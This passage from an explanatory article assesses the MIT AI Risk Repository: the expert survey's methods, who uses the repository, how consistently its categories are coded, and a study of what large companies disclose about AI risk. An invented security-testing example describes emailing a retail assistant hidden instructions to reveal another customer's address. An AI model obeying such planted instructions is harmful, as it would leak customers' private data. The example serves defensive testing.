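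The risks also overlap. If a lab rushed out a model to beat a rival and someone used it to make a bioweapon, that one event could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons, so MIT Sloan warns against combining the percentages into a single figure. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they were all the same event under different names. The team didn't ask the panel to estimate this overall chance.

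Panellists also differed in how they scored risks that cause other risks. One revised their scores for competitive dynamics because severe scenarios can be traced back to it. Another rated lack of transparency low because they counted its harms under other risks. If everyone had scored causes the second way, competitive dynamics would probably have ranked lower.

The threshold for catastrophe is a bigger problem. A loss of $100 billion over five years meets it. That is $20 billion a year, and one panellist wrote that AI-enabled scams already cost more. Most of the panel can't have read the scale this way, or their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from cyberattacks would be far above 21%. Another panellist pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing a year's work would count as a catastrophe, even if society was flourishing. The ratings don't show how many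 panellists were thinking of money and how many of mass death. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

It is also unclear whether the panel took "harm" to mean all harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm that AI adds, and one panellist asked which was meant. Fraud and cyberattacks existed before AI, so the two readings could give very different answers.

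None of these percentages is a measured frequency, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate one from, as there is for machine failures. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. They still argue, citing dam safety guidelines, that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. Thompson made a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the press release. Both comparisons make the panel's beliefs seem more precise than they are.

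Slattery was more careful in his interview with Burnham. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," he said, only that experts think they deserve attention now. The survey can support that more limited claim, although the panel answered in autumn 2025 and AI has advanced considerably since.

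## Who the repository is for, how it is used and what he wants studied next

Slattery told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy in August 2024 that the repository was for policymakers, researchers, industry professionals and AI safety experts worldwide. He wanted them to see how fractured the existing lists of risks were, but he didn't say what each group should do about it. The practical instructions come from the co-authored paper and the launch coverage, so they are more the team's than his.

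### What each audience is meant to do

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist during design reviews. Auditors could organise an audit around the seven domains and ask a company to document how it handles each relevant subdomain. Researchers could look for subjects that few frameworks cover, or use the categories to combine results from different studies. MIT Sloan also suggests using the repository for teaching. AI safety experts are another audience. Soroush Pour, a co-author who runs a company that tests AI systems, said in MIT CSAIL's launch release that without a comprehensive database, evaluators don't know which risks to look for.

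The advice for policymakers is less convincing. Slattery and colleagues say that the repository's entries can make vague legal terms such as "high-risk AI systems" more concrete. But the EU AI Act defines high-risk systems largely by their use, such as hiring or credit decisions, while the repository sorts risks by cause and kind of harm. A regulator would have to match one classification to the other.

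The paper also recommends using the causal taxonomy to choose policy tools, with training requirements for risks caused by human decisions and technical standards for those caused by AI systems. This would be a poor way to choose a policy because the codes depend on how each source document words its warning. For example, a framework might attribute wrong medical advice to an AI system when the best remedy is to train the doctors who use it.

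Slattery said in the 2024 interview that the repository "will need some modification before it is useful for most audiences". According to the 2026 paper, people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, might do better with a taxonomy made for that field.

### From a database entry to a penetration test

When the interviewer asked whether naming risks in this way can reduce them, Slattery gave the example of the subdomain "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". He said organizations that know about such weaknesses can deal with them before deployment, for instance through security protocols or penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find where it breaks.

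He didn't spell out the steps, so the example here is invented. A retailer wants to release an assistant that reads customers' emails and looks up their orders.

1. A developer filters the database for the Privacy and security domain and then for this subdomain, which covers weaknesses in AI systems, in the software tools for building them and in hardware.
2. The developer reads the entries, checks the unclear ones against the cited pages and drops those that don't apply.
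3. The team turns the remaining entries into questions about its own product. Can an outsider put text in front of the assistant? Anyone who sends an email can.
4. A tester sends an email with hidden instructions to reply with another customer's address.
5. If the assistant obeys, the team limits its access to the sender's own orders, and the tester tries again before release.

The repository helps with the first two steps and perhaps the third. The rest is ordinary security work. A retailer with a good security team would probably have run the test anyway, so the repository would be more useful to a team that had only worried about rude replies.

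The timing filter can also mislead users, because the timing code records when a risk occurs, not when somebody should act on it. A developer who filters for pre-deployment risks because the product isn't out yet would miss attacks on a live assistant, which count as post-deployment. Slattery and colleagues come close to encouraging this mistake when they point organizations concerned with development-phase safety to the 13% of risks coded as pre-deployment.

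Slattery also picked an easy case. Companies were running penetration tests long before chatbots existed, but there is no comparable test for competitive dynamics or power centralization.

### Who uses it

TechCrunch covered the repository's launch in August 2024 and questioned whether anyone would use it and whether agreement on the risks would be enough to bring about competent regulation.

Slattery said in his interview that more than 35,000 people had used the repository's website in less than a week. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now counts more than 370,000 users, 800,000 page views and 360 citations of its work. These are all the project's own figures. The Initiative's totals work out to about two page views per user, so most visitors don't seem to stay long, although anyone who copies the spreadsheet can keep using it without returning to the site.

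The 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cite the repository. This is good evidence that people who advise governments know about it, but not that any government acted on it. Bengio also wrote a testimonial for the project's website, so his praise and the report's citations shouldn't count as entirely separate endorsements. Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) lists the project in connection with the 2025 AI Action Summit, which recognizes the project but doesn't show that anyone used it.

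There are fewer examples of organizations building something with the repository. The most specific comes from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, says in a testimonial on the initiative's website that the repository gave the company a structured starting point for its own risk taxonomy. Credo AI made the kind of modification Slattery predicted. Its framework links more than 100 regulations and 100 controls to just over 80 risk scenarios, far fewer than the 1,600 entries the repository held at the time.

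Incident mapping is weaker evidence of outside adoption than it first appears. The AI Incident Tracker sorts reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused harm, into the repository's categories. Madhu Srikumar of Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says mapping incidents this way helps the policy community have more grounded discussions. But Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker, is on the initiative's core team, and Sean McGregor of the Incident Database advises the initiative. The tracker shows that the taxonomy can be used to classify real incidents, but not that outsiders chose it over the alternatives.

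Independent accounts are scarce. At the launch, Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the project, said the repository helped her group find studies of niche risks such as military decision support, though her comment appeared in MIT CSAIL's own release. In *MIT launches living AI risk repository*, the law firm Burges Salmon thought many people would welcome a database that stays up to date. It also pointed readers to the OECD's incident monitor, which, unlike the repository, records severity. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *MIT’s AI Risk Database May Prompt Business to Change Processes*, called the repository a possible reference point and expected its impact to depend on how organizations used it.

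The best sign of outside use involves a companion project, the MIT team's taxonomy of mitigations. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), apparently by researchers outside the initiative, extends that taxonomy with categories drawn from responses to real incidents. The researchers argue that real-world practice is a better basis for a taxonomy than published frameworks alone.

None of these users describes a decision that the repository changed, such as a company holding back a product or a regulator rewriting a rule. There may have been some, since people rarely record which list made them think of a risk. People consult the repository and some build on it, which partly answers TechCrunch's doubt about its use, but its effect on their decisions is unknown.

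### Whether agreement leads to regulation

The team planned to answer such doubts by measuring how well organizations deal with the risks. Thompson said in the MIT CSAIL release that if everyone focused on one risk and overlooked others of similar importance, "that's something we should notice and address". Once experts had ranked the risks, the team would read public documents from influential developers and large companies to see whether these organizations' responses were in proportion to the experts' concerns.

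That plan guaranteed the repository only one user, the team itself. The plan is more promising as a reply to the doubt about regulation, and climate reporting offers a precedent. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study of companies that came out of the plan, describes how companies at first disclosed their emissions inconsistently. Researchers measured the gaps, a task force published a common framework in 2017, and international standards later made it mandatory. When the UK required listed companies to report emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

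The precedent shows that measurement can help make regulation possible. It also supports TechCrunch's doubt, because the 8% cut followed a legal requirement. Better data doesn't create the political will for such a requirement, and by 2026 Slattery thought that laws and treaties might be necessary. TechTarget's article on the expert survey, *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, described AI governance as still "fragmented and inconsistent across jurisdictions".

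### The same 24 categories for every dataset

The initiative now has separate datasets on risks, expert opinion, incidents, governance documents, mitigations and companies, all of which use the repository's subdomains. For example, a warning in a framework, a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool and a law against discriminatory algorithms can all carry the code for unfair discrimination, so anyone can count how often the subject comes up in each dataset. MIT FutureTech's *MIT AI Risk Navigator* is an interactive tool that lets users move between the datasets by subdomain.

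This makes it possible to compare the launch figures for frameworks with the new figures for companies. The table does so for the three subdomains that the most frameworks mentioned in 2024 and the three that Slattery was surprised to find mentioned so rarely.

| Subdomain | Frameworks mentioning it, 2024 | 100 largest companies acknowledging it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 41% |
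| Compromise of privacy | 61% | 26% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% | 18% |
| Competitive dynamics | 12% | 0% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 12% | 0% |
| AI welfare and rights | 2% | 0% |

Companies are silent on the subjects that most frameworks left out. This is what you would expect from Slattery's argument if companies took their idea of AI risk from those frameworks. But the pattern would look the same if companies and frameworks both left out subjects because no single organization can do much about them.

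Such comparisons work only if people apply the codes consistently, which Slattery and colleagues had not tested. The first relevant data come from the company study, in which human reviewers independently labelled a sample of passages from company documents. Saeri and colleagues scored each pair of reviewers by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number of different labels they used between them. If one reviewer marks a passage as fraud and discrimination and the other marks it only as fraud, the score is 0.5. The average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

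That is mediocre agreement for reviewers working on the same project, and outsiders might agree less. In one passage, Intel warns that people can manipulate language models into spreading misinformation, phishing emails or social engineering attacks. The team labelled the warning as fraud and scams, but another reader could reasonably have added disinformation.

Broad categories cause a different problem. A bank's worry about AI-written malware, an expert's worry about engineered pandemics and a treaty on autonomous weapons all fall under "weapons and cyberattacks". The numbers would match even though the three have very little in common.

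### What large companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (October 2026) contains the initiative's main results on companies. Slattery helped conceive the study, edit it and raise money for it, but others did the analysis and wrote the first draft. The team studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. It collected 539 public documents, mostly in January and February 2026, including an annual report from every company. A language model searched passages for the 24 risks, and a human reviewer made the final decision for each company and risk.

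An acknowledgement is a statement that recognises an AI risk as real or relevant, even if the company does nothing about it. By this standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, and the other 68 named about four risks each. Among the 1,000 largest companies, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

Companies said little about most of the risks that the expert survey had rated most severe. The exception was weapons and cyberattacks, which 35% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged. Of the same 100, 16% acknowledged false information and 4% acknowledged dangerous capabilities. None acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics, and only one company in the whole sample of 200 acknowledged the latter.

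Companies paid more attention to risks that experts thought their sector was vulnerable to. Among the largest 100, each additional point of vulnerability on the experts' five-point scale went with a 7.4-percentage-point higher chance that a company would acknowledge the risk. Even so, companies in sectors that the experts called extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time. Companies were not visibly more likely to acknowledge risks that the experts held them responsible for. The experts thought that companies deploying AI had a strong responsibility for multi-agent risks, for example, but at most one of the 96 deployers in the top 100 mentioned them.

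Saeri and colleagues call power centralization, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities "blind spots". The term is too strong, because a company can know about a risk and choose not to publish anything about it. Annual reports, which made up 41% of the documents, mostly deal with threats to the company's own finances, and few lawyers would approve a statement that the company was becoming too powerful. Saeri and colleagues recognise that disclosure is an imperfect guide to what companies know or do. They emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 responded.

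The figures for AI developers are especially easy to misread. Of the 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones). But the team left out model cards, the documents that accompany individual models, where developers often report tests for misalignment and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because the sample included only publicly listed companies.

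Other counts show corporate disclosure of AI risk rising sharply. The Conference Board's *AI risks disclosure 2025* (2025) found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, reported AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that among more than 7,000 companies that file annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Both studies cover US filings, in which companies must describe material risks to themselves. A warning that competitors might use AI better would belong in such a filing but matches none of the repository's 24 subdomains. The MIT figures are therefore not a sign that disclosure has fallen.

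Saeri and colleagues propose three tiers of risk for companies to cover in future reports. Every large company would report on a few common risks, the risks its sector is vulnerable to, and the risks it is responsible for because of its role in AI. A large bank that deploys AI would report on cyberattacks, fraud and multi-agent risks. This proposal is the most concrete answer so far to Slattery's question about who needs to do what differently, although it covers what companies should report, not how they should run their systems.

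The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for this study, as it had for the expert survey. Some of the initiative's other funders are among the companies studied. According to Saeri and colleagues, none of them influenced the results.

### Mitigations and the unfinished index

The team has also collected mitigations, which make a list of risks more useful. Its first attempt, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents. The current version, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page, has 2,206 from 47 frameworks, after the team searched more than 12,000 records and received 90 further suggestions from experts. Each mitigation has codes for what it aims to achieve and how it works, who should carry it out, at what stage, and which risk it addresses. The retailer in the earlier example could use these codes to find measures against security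 attacks that developers should take before release.

It would probably find fairly general advice. As with the risk repository, the team excluded documents about a single risk, which would rule out a detailed manual on securing language models. The initiative also warns that the database shows what people propose, not what organizations use or what works.

In the company study, the team had hoped to link each mitigation that a company reported to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some mitigation but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three described safeguards without saying which risks they addressed. The initiative now proposes a reporting standard called PRIMER to make such descriptions consistent.

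All this work feeds into the AI Risk Index, Slattery's current project, which is to cover more than 200 developers, enterprises and governance bodies according to Slattery's OECD profile. The parts are at different stages:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Ratings of severity, vulnerability and responsibility | Ratings of which mitigations suit which risks, and at what cost |
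| Companies | Public statements of 200 listed companies | Private practice; unlisted AI developers |
| Mitigations | 2,206 proposals | Evidence of use and effectiveness |
| Governance | More than 1,000 documents sorted by risk | What governments and regulators do in practice |
| Incidents | More than 1,400 classified cases | Harms that nobody reported, which Thompson says are the majority |

The index is supposed to compare organizations' practices with experts' recommendations, but the company study compares only companies' statements with experts' fears. To build the index, the team would have to survey companies about their internal practices, ask experts how feasible and costly each mitigation is, and extend the review to frontier developers and governments. Thompson's 2026 slides for NIST list all three tasks under "Gaps we would like help to fill", so the initiative may not yet have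 the money or partners to do them.
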